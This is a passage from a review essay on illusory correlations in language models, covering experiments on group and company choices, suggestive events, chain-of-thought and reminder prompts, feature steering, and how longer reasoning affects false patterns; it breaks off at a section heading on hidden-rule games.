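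In another task from the 2024 paper, Carro and colleagues used no rating scale and asked the same models to write news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts that reported spurious correlations. GPT-4o-Mini claimed a definite or possible causal effect in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. An earlier study had found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. The models therefore make some unsupported causal claims without a scale that encourages them, but at rates closer to the human rate.

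Neither paper tested reasoning models, and the contingency prompt required a number without any explanation, so the three models tested could not write out the counts first. Both papers leave chain-of-thought prompting to future work, and no later study appears to have given the contingency task to reasoning models. Reasoning models might do much better, since finding that ΔP is zero takes only four counts and a subtraction.

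### Groups, companies and suggestive events

Mai and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on three tasks adapted from psychology. In the first, a participant reads 39 statements about animals from two groups. Some describe good acts, such as a squirrel sharing his winter nuts with an elderly turtle, and others describe bad ones, such as a skunk stealing a berry from the market. The larger group has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so 69% of the acts in each group are good. The participant then chooses which group a new teammate should come from.

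The second task presents 24 statements about one company, 16 of them favourable, and 12 about another, 8 of them favourable. The participant chooses which company's stock to buy. In both tasks, a preference for the larger side would count as an illusory correlation, because the proportion of good behaviour or good news is the same on both sides.

The third task consists of two short stories. In one, the number of emails between your boss and a coworker jumps the day before you are turned down for promotion. In the other, the families of three construction company owners all stay at the same bed and breakfast. Later, all three companies raise their prices sharply, and you make money on their stock. The participant rates from 1 to 7 how connected the events may be.

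Mai and colleagues recruited 100 people for each task and kept 99, 99 and 91 after exclusions. They also collected 100 answers per task from each of nine models.

| | Chose smaller group | Chose smaller company | Linked events (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
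| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama-8B-IT | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-IT | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-IT | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

All nine models chose the smaller group significantly less than half the time, and six chose the smaller company significantly less than half the time. Eight rated the events significantly above 4, as did people. On average, the models chose the smaller group 31 percentage points less often than people did, chose the smaller company 9 points less often, and rated the events 23.7% higher. Newer models were not consistently closer to neutral. For example, GPT-5.2 chose between the companies almost evenly but rated the events much higher than GPT-3.5 did.

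The comparison with humans has a weakness in the two choice tasks, because 100 answers from one model are more like one person answering 100 times than 100 people answering once. A crowd can split evenly even if each person has a firm preference, while a single model with a slight preference may give the same answer nearly every time.

The choice tasks also had no option for "no difference", and Mai and colleagues discarded answers that contained no choice, at most 6 of 100 for any model. In the first task, participants were asked only for a preference and were told that there was no right or wrong answer, so choosing the larger group is weaker evidence of a false belief than stating that its members behave better.

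### When the larger group is the better choice

A more basic objection is to the 50% baseline. The two groups behave equally well in the statements, but the statements are only samples of their behaviour. Costello and Watts (2019) argue in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* that a rational reader should expect slightly better behaviour from the larger group.

Their argument starts with a uniform prior, which means that before reading anything, the reader considers every rate of good behaviour from 0 to 1 equally likely. After seeing K good acts among N, the expected rate is then

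(K + 1) / (N + 2).

Statisticians call this the rule of succession. It adds one good act and one bad act to the observed counts, which pulls the estimate towards one half, more strongly for small samples. For 18 good acts out of 26, the expected rate is 19/28, or 0.679. For 9 out of 13, it is 10/15, or 0.667. The same calculation gives 0.654 for the larger company and 0.643 for the smaller.

These differences are only about one percentage point, but a forced choice does not show how small they are. A reader who followed the rule exactly would always pick the larger group. Their 0% rate of choosing the smaller group would be further from an even split than any model's rate in the table.

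People's errors are larger than the rule alone can explain. Hamilton and Gifford used the same counts in their 1976 study of illusory correlation. According to Costello and Watts, the participants' answers implied that good behaviour made up 66% of the larger group's acts and 56% of the smaller group's. In *The effect of shared distinctiveness on source memory*, participants judged negative words to make up 46% of the words from a smaller source and 39% of those from a larger one. Costello and Watts combine the rule with noisy reasoning to explain how people judge such associations. Mai and colleagues did not ask for estimated rates, so their results do not show how large a gap a model would estimate.

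The rule also implies that the difference should shrink as the samples grow, but the evidence from people is mixed. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* cites one study in which illusory correlation disappeared with more training and another in which it persisted.

Mai and colleagues ran a control that addresses the argument from a uniform prior. They gave the larger group the lower rate, with 16 good acts of 24 against 9 of 13. Under the rule of succession, the smaller group now has the higher estimated rate, 0.667 to 0.654. For the companies, the larger had 14 favourable statements of 22 and the smaller had 8 of 12, so the smaller again has the higher estimate, 0.643 to 0.625. The next table shows how often four models chose the smaller side in this control and in a second control, where both sides had the same number of statements and the same rate. In the second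 control, the "smaller" side is the one that was smaller in the original task.

| Chose the smaller side | Groups, equal size and rate | Groups, larger has lower rate | Companies, equal size and rate | Companies, larger has lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 31% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 52% | 28% | 64% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48% | 35% | 46% | 40% |

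When the larger side had the lower rate, the models still chose the smaller side significantly less than half the time in seven of the eight cases, which a uniform prior cannot justify. The models could use rates, though. When the two sides were about the same size but had clearly different rates, they favoured the higher rate in seven of eight cases, six of them significantly.

The control does not rule out other reasons for favouring the larger side. A reader who starts out more strongly convinced that rates are near one half would still favour it. That prior belief would have to be equivalent to more than about five observations for the groups, or eight for the companies, whereas the uniform prior is equivalent to two. An investor who dislikes uncertainty might also choose the company with more reports, because its estimated rate is more reliable.

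The evidence is weaker for companies than for groups. When the other group had more statements and a lower rate, choices of the smaller group fell by 10 to 24 points compared with the equal-size version. For companies, they fell by only 2 to 8 points. If each figure rests on 100 answers, as in the main test, none of the company changes is clearly more than chance. But the lower rate should have pushed choices the other way, so these falls may understate how much size matters.

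Hamilton and Gifford also ran an experiment in which most acts were bad, which suggests a better test of whether a model applies the rule of succession or simply counts good acts. With 8 good acts of 26 in the larger group and 4 of 13 in the smaller, the rule gives 0.321 and 0.333, so it slightly favours the smaller group. Counting good acts would favour the larger group, by 8 to 4. Most statements were favourable in all of Mai and colleagues' original tasks, so both methods lead to the same choice there.

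### How much suggestive events support a connection

The baseline for the stories, a rating of 4 or "uncertain", is also debatable. When the families of three competing business owners stay at the same place and all three businesses then raise their prices, a reader might reasonably suspect an agreement. The promotion story has more innocent explanations, such as a boss and a coworker exchanging emails about an urgent project, so a rating below 4 could be reasonable. Asking how far the events "may be connected" also invites participants to rate a mere possibility. The right baseline could therefore be above or below 4, and the human average doesn't establish it because people also see connections too readily.

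The controls for this task allow a comparison that does not depend on the midpoint. In one version, the timing contradicts the connection; for instance, the promotion decision came before the emails. In another, records show that the coworker influenced the promotion committee and that the owners agreed on prices during their stay.

| Average rating | Evidence against | Original stories | Direct evidence |
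|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models responded to the strength of the evidence. But GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Llama rated the original stories about four fifths of the way from the versions with contrary evidence to those with direct evidence, while Qwen rated them about halfway. Whatever the correct rating is, it is hard to justify treating a burst of emails as nearly equivalent to a record of interference. Mai and colleagues report no human ratings for the altered versions, so it is unclear whether people would separate the original stories more clearly from those with direct evidence.

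They also added eight stories, and the averages over all ten remained above 4, from 4.54 for Qwen to 6.17 for GPT-5.2. Some of the new stories give more reason for suspicion than the originals. In one, an insurance assessor contacts a repair company, then partly rejects your claim and recommends that same company. A high rating for that story is even weaker evidence of an illusion.

### What step-by-step prompting changed

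Mai and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting by adding "Let's think step by step" to the end of each prompt. The average gap between models and people narrowed in all three tasks.

| Gap between models and people | Original prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of smaller group | 31 points lower | 20 points lower |
| Choice of smaller company | 9 points lower | 6 points lower |
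| Rating of linked events | 23.7% higher | 11% higher |

The first column covers all nine models. The text does not list the models behind the second column, and the appendix discusses only "three GPT models" separately, so some of the narrowing could come from a different mix of models.

The individual results in the main table show how much this could matter. Mai and colleagues tested other temperatures on three GPT models and four open-source ones. If they used a similar set of seven here, the gap for those models under the original prompt would have been 28 to 33 points for groups, 17% to 31% for events, and 4 to 15 points for companies. With chain-of-thought, the gaps were 20 points for groups and 11% for events, both below those ranges, so the improvement is probably real. The chain-of-thought gap for companies was 6 points, which is within the range and could mean no improvement at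 all. Mai and colleagues claim a partial improvement only for groups and events.

The GPT results have the same problem. With chain-of-thought prompting, the three GPT models chose the smaller company 16.3 percentage points less often than people did, or about 24% of the time. Without it, their average was between 12% and 24%, depending on which three of the four GPT models in the main table were included. Their event ratings with chain-of-thought prompting were 13.9% above the human average, or about 4.9. Without it, any three GPT models in the table would average at least 5.3.

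The change in event ratings looks fairly large when measured from the "uncertain" midpoint. The models' ratings started 1.37 points above the midpoint and ended about 0.8 points above it, while people's ratings were 0.34 points above. Writing out the steps may have prompted the models to consider other explanations, although Mai and colleagues do not report how the models' written reasoning changed.

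A model that reasoned perfectly might still not split its answers evenly in the choice tasks. It could count the statements, find that both groups behave well 69% of the time, and still have to name one. If it broke the tie by choosing the group with more evidence, its answers would look like those of a model that never counted.

### A distilled reasoning model and its Llama counterpart

Only one of the nine models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, allows a rough comparison between trained reasoning and ordinary chat tuning. It is a Llama model that the company DeepSeek distilled from R1, its larger reasoning model, by training it on text R1 wrote. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 can also reason before they answer, but Mai and colleagues do not say which reasoning setting they used.

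The distilled model chose the smaller group in 28% of its answers, closer to an even split than Llama-8B-IT's 17%. For companies, the distilled model was further from an even split, at 37% compared with Llama's 48%. On the events, the distilled model's average was 4.14, lower than people's, while Llama's was 5.94.

With about 100 answers per figure, both 11-point differences could be due to chance. The difference of 1.8 rating points is almost 16 times its standard error, so chance does not explain it. The results suggest that the distilled model is more cautious about suggestive events, but they provide little evidence about the other two tasks.

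These results do not establish that reasoning is the cause. Mai and colleagues identify their Llama model as Llama 3 Instruct but do not say which Llama version DeepSeek started from, so the two models may differ in more than reasoning. Distillation also changes a model's answering style, and the model could have learned caution as well as reasoning from R1's text. Comparing the same model at different reasoning lengths avoids some of these problems.

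The distilled model's explanations were also sometimes incautious. Mai and colleagues labelled the arguments that three of the models gave by type. In the event task, 20.5% of the distilled model's labels concerned a competitive threat, such as that the coworker might have been trying to undermine the promotion. Another 12.5% concerned restraint, such as noting that the timing could be a coincidence. In the groups task, the model's most distinctive habit was to set up criteria that treated the number of statements as a sign of quality.

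### Reminders that spell out the check

Besides asking models to think step by step, which leaves the steps unspecified, Mai and colleagues tried reminder prompts that spelled them out. For groups and companies, the reminder told the model to label each statement as positive or negative, calculate each side's proportion of positive statements, and choose the side with the higher proportion. It included an example of two groups of different sizes with equal proportions. For the events, the reminder told the model to outline alternative explanations, weigh the evidence for and against, and acknowledge uncertainty.

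| | Smaller group, original → reminder | Smaller company, original → reminder | Linked events, original → reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B-IT | 17% → 25% | 48% → 50% | 5.94 → 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% → 50% | 37% → 52% | 4.14 → 3.44 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 11% → 24% | 66% → 60% | 5.12 → 3.80 |

The distilled model reached an almost exactly even split in both choice tasks. Llama and Gemma still strongly preferred the larger group, and Llama's eight-point change could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that a model trained to write long chains of thought is better at following a counting procedure it is given. That remains a guess, because there were only three models and the two Llama-based ones were imperfectly matched.

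The event ratings fell in all three models, and in the distilled model they fell to 3.44, well below 4. By the paper's baseline, that rating means the model now considered a connection unlikely when the evidence left it uncertain. Mai and colleagues did not report how the reminders affected the stories with direct evidence or the groups with truly different rates. Without those results, it is unclear whether the models became better at judging evidence or only more reluctant to accept any connection.

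The reminders also made the prompts longer, so their wording was not the only change. Mai and colleagues tested a placeholder of similar length that gave only general instructions, such as to read carefully and justify the answer. They report how it affected the models' internal activity, but they don't report its effect on the models' choices or ratings. Any additional request for a justification might have produced part of the behavioural change.

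### Steering internal features

Mai and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect of the reminders without changing the prompt. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the words that activate it most. A feature might respond to harmful behaviour or to statements about time.

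When the event reminder was present, features for analytical language became more active and features for story details became less active. In the groups task, features for negative behaviour became 9.0% to 16.7% more active. Mai and colleagues take these shifts as a clue to what causes the illusions.

A simpler explanation is that the features responded to the words in the reminders. The event reminder mentions alternative explanations and weighing evidence, and the groups reminder mentions negative, harmful and careless acts. The placeholder controls for length but contains none of these words, so it can't rule out this explanation.

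Steering is a stronger test because it changes the internal activity and then observes the answers. For each feature k, the researchers calculated Δs_k, the average change in its activity when they added the reminder. They selected the ten features that changed most and altered the model's internal state h as it generated each new token, the unit of text that a model produces, according to

h′ = h + α Σ Δs_k w_k.

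Here w_k is the direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to feature k, and α = 0.001 sets the strength of the change.

Steering moved the models towards neutral in most cases. Llama's rate of choosing the smaller group rose from 17% to 35%, the distilled model's from 28% to 57%, and Gemma's from 11% to 32%. Their event ratings fell to 4.48, 3.80 and 4.04. Llama's company choices were already close to even and hardly changed.

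Controls on Llama give the result only partial support.

| Llama-8B-IT | Chose smaller group | Linked events |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17% | 5.94 |
| The ten features that changed most | 35% | 4.48 |
| Ten randomly selected features | 29% | 5.31 |
| A random direction of equal size | 15% | 5.88 |
| The chosen direction, reversed | 19% | 5.98 |

The random direction had almost no effect, so disturbing the model by the same amount is not enough. But ten randomly selected features produced two thirds of the improvement on groups, and 29% is not clearly different from 35% with samples of this size. On events they produced less than half, so the selected features matter more there. The random features kept the changes the reminder had caused in them, which may explain why they also helped. If so, the effect of a reminder is spread over many features and does not depend on the particular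 ten.

Reversing the selected features did not strengthen Llama's illusion of a connection, as it should have if those features controlled its strength. The event rating had room to rise but stayed at about 5.98, while the number of invalid answers increased to 37. Stronger steering in the intended direction also produced more invalid answers. At five times the original strength, the event rating fell to 4.06, but 32 of 100 answers were invalid, compared with 3 at the original strength.

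The feature results are least certain for the distilled reasoning model. According to the appendix, Mai and colleagues analysed it with the same autoencoder they used for Llama 3 Instruct, though the two models' internal activity may be organised differently. Steering still changed the distilled model's answers, but the feature labels may not describe what the features do in that model.

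## What changes when the same model reasons for longer

Researchers can separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models by asking one model the same questions while varying how long it reasons. In such tests, longer reasoning led some models to rely more on irrelevant information, but it also helped with logic, adding up evidence and breaking an obvious pattern. None of the known tests uses random number series, though simple arithmetic suggests what to expect there.

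### How a longer search finds more accidental fits

Suppose a model tries candidate rules one after another, and each has a chance p of fitting a random series by luck. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of m candidates fits is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one accidental fit is 9.6% with ten candidates and 63% with a hundred. o3's rule about greatest common divisors and digital roots looks like the product of such a search. In practice, the true chance is lower than the formula gives, because many candidates are variants of one another and fit or fail together.

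The remedy is to require a better fit as the model tries more candidates. If the model tries m candidates and accepts only rules whose chance of fitting by luck is at most 1%/m, the overall chance of accepting an accidental fit is at most 1%, whether or not the candidates are independent. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. With a hundred candidates, the model would accept a rule only if its chance of fitting by luck were at most 1 in 10,000.

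Under the length test, a rule chosen from a hundred candidates must save an extra log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, about as much information as one random integer between 1 and 99 contains. Searching a hundred rules therefore offsets the evidence from about one term, and a series of five terms provides little evidence to begin with. Alternatively, the model could set one term aside and test the winning rule on it. A rule that fit the other terms by accident would predict a random integer in that range correctly only about once in 99 tries.

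A longer search is also more likely to find a real rule, and a model may use the extra text for checking instead of searching, so longer reasoning could help or hurt overall.

### Predicting grades from students' habits

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which reasoning models get worse as they reason for longer. In one, the model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, from the student's stress level, gender, and daily hours of study, sleep, social life, physical activity and extracurricular activities. The data come from a public dataset in which study hours have a correlation of 0.73 with grades, while several other features have little or none. The basic version of the task includes no data on other students, so the model has to rely on its prior expectations about which features matter.

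The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two main ways. In the controlled setup, they gave Claude and the open-weight models a budget of reasoning tokens in the prompt and told them to use all of it. OpenAI's models had low, medium and high settings instead, and their reasoning could not be turned off. In the natural setup, the researchers asked only for step-by-step analysis and ranked five answers to each question by length.

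One student with a true grade of 7.3 shows what can go wrong.

| Reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4 | Predicted grade |
|---|---|
| None | 7.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | 6.7 |
| 16,384 tokens | 5 |

The student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and spent 9 on physical activity. In both chains of thought, the model treated the exercise as alarming and inferred that the student was exhausted, which is not in the record. The five activities add up to exactly 24 hours, as they do in the other records that Gema and colleagues show. Time spent on exercise has already reduced the time available for study, so lowering the grade again for the exercise may count the same effect twice.

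Across the 500 test students, Opus 4's predictions also followed study hours less closely with larger reasoning budgets and depended more on sleep, physical activity and stress. Gema and colleagues call these illusory correlations. They are closer to unsupported associations than to accidental fits, because the model had no set of grades to search for a rule.

The effect was far from universal. Gema and colleagues counted a change as a trend only if the typical error moved by more than 0.05 grade points and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

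| Effect of a larger budget, no worked examples | Models |
|---|---|
| Worse predictions | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini |
| Partly worse | DeepSeek R1 |
| Better predictions | Qwen3-32B |
| Noisy or flat | Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini, QwQ-32B |

In the natural setup, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse. DeepSeek R1's errors are hard to interpret because in several cases it gave the student's ID number instead of a grade.

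Pressure to keep reasoning may explain part of the harm. When the prompt included a note that the models did not need to use the whole budget, the predictions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 deteriorated less. That fits the mostly flat results in the natural setup, although answers may also have varied less in length there.

### What worked examples change

Gema and colleagues also ran the task with 8 or 16 other students and their grades in the prompt. Every model made smaller errors, and longer reasoning stopped making predictions worse for every model except o3-mini. Opus 4's predictions followed study hours more closely at every reasoning budget.

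The models often looked for a similar student among the examples. In one case, Opus 4 had to predict the grade of a highly stressed student who studied for 9.5 hours and slept for 5.4. The prompt included another highly stressed student who studied for 9.4 hours, slept for 5.2 and had a grade of 8.98. Opus 4 predicted 8.7 without extended reasoning and 8.9 with the largest reasoning budget, and the true grade was also 8.98. Longer reasoning did slightly better here because the prompt included a relevant example for comparison.

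Examples help only if they resemble the case being predicted. In a modified dataset, study hours correlated positively with grades overall (0.63) but negatively within each subgroup (about −0.96), a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The models' typical error in predicting a student's grade was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the student's own subgroup, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different one. Varying the length of reasoning from 100 to 20,000 tokens made no noticeable difference. This is partly a limit of the data, since examples from one subgroup give little information about how high the grades are in another.

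### Finding a use for irrelevant numbers

A counting task in the same study produced a clearer case of an invented pattern. In the prompt, you have a board game and a video game, and the question is how many games you have. The prompt also includes several irrelevant details: a 13% probability that the games came from abroad, a 61% probability about who gave them to you, and a friend's guess that you probably have no more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2.

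Opus 4 correctly answered 2 without extended reasoning. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 several times but kept returning to the percentages, and answered 26. It justified this answer with 13 × 2 = 26, which is even and below 38. But every positive even number below 38 meets those conditions, including the correct answer. A long search with several numbers to combine will easily find something that passes such a weak test.

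Across 2,500 questions of this type, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. Its accuracy fell to about 80% when the irrelevant material was computer code. OpenAI's o3 stayed nearly perfect on the numerical version and improved with larger reasoning budgets on the code version. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B did better on the numerical version with short reasoning than with none, and then levelled off. Irrelevant remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about two points, so the distraction seems to depend on whether the material looks usable.

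The shortest condition, labelled "no reasoning", sometimes includes reasoning in the visible answer. In the board-game example, Opus 4 listed the given facts, identified the relevant one and added 1 + 1. In such cases, the experiment compares a short chain of thought with a long one.

### Tasks where explaining gets in the way

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave earlier evidence that reasoning can reduce accuracy. They tested models with and without chain-of-thought prompting on six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words. Chain-of-thought prompting generally lowered performance on three of the tasks, including face recognition. The table shows results for four of the six, first for direct answers and then for chain-of-thought prompting.

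| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar, accuracy | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Vehicle labels, passes needed to learn them | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Logical inconsistency, accuracy | 53.2% → 93.9% | 65.2% → 67.5% | 62.7% → 58.8% |
| Apartment choice, accuracy | 80% → 87% | 81% → 95% | 72% → 84% |

In the grammar task, the model is given 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules, then judges whether a new string follows them. Half of the new strings do, and the rest have one letter changed. Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which does not separate false alarms (accepting an altered string) from misses (rejecting a valid one). The drop in accuracy with chain-of-thought therefore does not show that it made the models find more patterns.

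Their largest reported drop, 36 points, comes from comparing two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of it. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset of the grammar questions, while GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 94.0% on the same subset.

The vehicle task is more relevant to false patterns. The model learns which of two classes each of ten vehicles belongs to, with feedback after every guess. One feature, such as whether the vehicle suits a warm or a cold climate, predicts the class 80% of the time. Each vehicle also has a unique licence plate, so a model that remembers the earlier feedback can get every answer right. When GPT-4o answered directly, it classified all ten correctly by its second or third pass. With chain-of-thought prompting, it still averaged eight out of ten after 15 passes.

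The climate rule alone would score eight out of ten. GPT-4o appears to have kept using the rule even though the feedback repeatedly contradicted it and the correct answers were in the prompt. Its reasoning did help on the first pass, when there was no feedback to draw on and a general rule was the best guide.

When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and check for earlier matches, it classified every vehicle correctly by the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without chain-of-thought. So the model could do the right check in its chain of thought, but usually did not do it unless told to.

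### Where longer reasoning helps

The other half of the table deserves as much weight, especially because Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they suspected reasoning might fail. In the logic task, a model decides whether two statements can both be true. GPT-4o scored near chance when it answered directly and 93.9% after reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 55.6% to 81.6% on the same questions, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse after reasoning.

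In the apartment task, the model must weigh good and bad facts about four apartments and choose the best. All three models in the table improved when one apartment was clearly better than the rest. Writing out the steps let them add up the importance of many features, which people struggle to hold in memory. Similar counting would help a model compare two groups or companies fairly.

An early study, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), found a similar benefit on cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Responding step by step helped ChatGPT models avoid the wrong answers, though they still solved most of the puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer.

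Gema and colleagues also found several tasks where longer reasoning helped a model resist a misleading pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 got better at breaking a repetitive sequence when instructed to, and at using a symbol with a new meaning, such as π = 462. All three models tested on these tasks got better at copying ungrammatical sentences without correcting them. On two other tasks, the prompt contained examples that suggested the wrong rule. Most models were nearly perfect on these at every reasoning length, so longer reasoning made little difference.

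On logic puzzles, the effect of longer reasoning depended on how length was varied. With assigned budgets, Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved more puzzles as its reasoning grew longer. In the natural setup, all nine models did worse on their longer answers. A model may write a longer answer because it is already stuck, in which case the extra length didn't cause the error. Assigned budgets avoid this problem, so they give better evidence of what extra reasoning does.

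*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about what other people believe or intend, longer deliberation went with more failures. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced those failures, which suggests that the length itself did some of the harm. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped a model reconsider an overly literal reading on questions about social intent, but it hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. These results fit a pattern that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length up to a point and then falls.

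### False alarms with thinking on and off

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, which does not distinguish false alarms from misses. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured the two errors separately on two detection tasks. Models had to flag unsafe text in one task and answers unsupported by a source document in the other. They responded either directly or after reasoning. For models that reason by default, the researchers turned reasoning off by supplying an empty reasoning section.

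Reasoning generally improved overall accuracy, but it could reduce the share of unsafe texts caught when few false alarms were allowed. Each text's score was the probability that the model assigned to "unsafe", and the threshold was set so that the model flagged no more than 1% of safe texts. Under that limit, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for the task caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning, but only 13.8% with it.

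This happened because reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1. At the default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. At the strict threshold, its d′ fell to about 1.2, compared with 2.1 for the version without reasoning. These values are approximate because the rates are averages over several datasets. Still, they show that measuring sensitivity at only one threshold can miss a weakness that appears when false alarms must be rare.

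Chegini and colleagues also interrupted chains of thought after each token and checked the model's verdict at that point. For one safe text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. The average probability also rose across all the safe texts that the model ended up flagging. That average is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes only cases that ended with a high probability and leaves out any chains that led the model away from a false alarm.

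A model may also reason without making the check that would expose an error. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much different sources influenced four models, with thinking on and off. In both modes, sources with specious numbers were about as persuasive as sources with plausible ones. The models did give very little weight to specious methods, so they were not accepting everything.

### Random sequences and base models

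The known comparisons of models with thinking on and off do not cover coin flips or other random sequences either. Several studies have tested how models produce, predict or judge such sequences, beginning with work on GPT models such as *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023). They do not isolate the effect of reasoning, but some compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

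In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models saw the results of previous flips and predicted the next one. The researchers measured how far the model's probabilities were from the coin's. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model predicts heads with 80% probability, the distance is 0.2. Base models were generally closer than instruction-tuned ones, and did best when the coin was fair or only slightly biased. With dice, both kinds improved as they saw more rolls, but the base models improved more. Base models also did better on randomness in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025).

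This gives some indirect support to the idea that instruction tuning contributes to false patterns. It is indirect because predicting a coin flip does not require a model to explain anything. A base model could assign sensible probabilities to heads and tails and still write a rule when prompted for one.

Models also represent randomness inaccurately. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), six models generated binary sequences that switched between the two outcomes too often, whether the prompt described coin flips, dice or patients assigned to treatments. Llama 3.1 switched 80% of the time in the treatment version, while a fair process switches half the time. The models probably did not copy this pattern from examples, since heads-and-tails sequences are rare in large text collections and tend to follow heads with another heads.

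If a model used the same expectation to judge a sequence, ordinary streaks would look suspicious. Twenty flips of a fair coin contain a run of at least four identical results about 77% of the time, compared with about 11% for a sequence that switches with 80% probability at each step. A longer chain of thought would not correct this by itself, because the model would still be checking the data against the wrong idea of chance. A test of how models generate sequences cannot establish whether they judge them this way.

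### What comparisons between models cannot show

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) illustrates the limits of comparing different models. It tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points, and models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode. The paper warns that this null result does not show that the groups are alike. Reasoning could have helped some models and harmed others, or better training could have hidden a harmful effect.

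*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that reasoning models were less robust than non-reasoning models to noisy input in most scenarios, and attributed this partly to the unusually clean data used to train reasoning models. Comparing different models combines the effects of training with the effects of a longer chain of thought during use. This also applies to the gap that Ishikawa and colleagues found on random series.

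Extra reasoning improved Qwen3-32B's grade predictions and worsened Opus 4's on the same students. Averaging over models could have hidden these effects, so it helps to compare each model with itself. By comparing its answers question by question, we can also check whether the extra reasoning removed a false pattern or introduced one.

A reasoning model with its chain of thought switched off still differs from an ordinary chat model because it has been trained to reason. To measure the effect of that training, researchers would need versions of the same model from before and after it, as the coin-flip studies have for instruction tuning.

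The most informative experiment on random number series would test one model on the same series at several assigned reasoning budgets, with a prompt that allows "random" as an answer. It would need to count rules that the series contradicts separately from rules that fit it by chance, because better checking and a longer search would affect the two counts differently.

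## How an early wrong rule carries through a chain

When a chain of thought settles on a wrong rule early, later steps can either expose the mistake or build on it. In the main study of this problem, which used games with hidden rules, reasoning models identified the unusual rules less often than large chat models did. Some of the reasoning models' chains kept a wrong rule even though it conflicted with a move already examined. Every game followed real rules, so this is only indirect evidence about patterns in noise.

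### Games with hidden rules

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, dice and blackjack and asked them to work out the rules. The study first appeared in May 2025 as *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. The later NeurIPS version, *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, adds several checks.

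Each transcript mixes normal rules with special rules that the researchers invented. A chess game has eight types of piece, four with a normal rule, such as moving diagonally, and four with a special one. There are six rules of each kind to choose from, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 combinations and one transcript for each. Every piece appears at least three times. The special rules include:

- moving any number of squares in a straight line, then exactly two squares vertically
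- jumping to the mirror-image position on the other side of the nearest blocking piece
- swapping places with a piece up to three squares away

In poker, five consecutive primes beat three of a kind, and in the dice game a roll with a prime total beats everything else.

The non-reasoning models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2. The reasoning models were o3, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok 3 Mini. GPT-4o also judged the answers. It compared each one with the hidden rule three times, and the majority verdict counted.

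### Scores on normal and special rules

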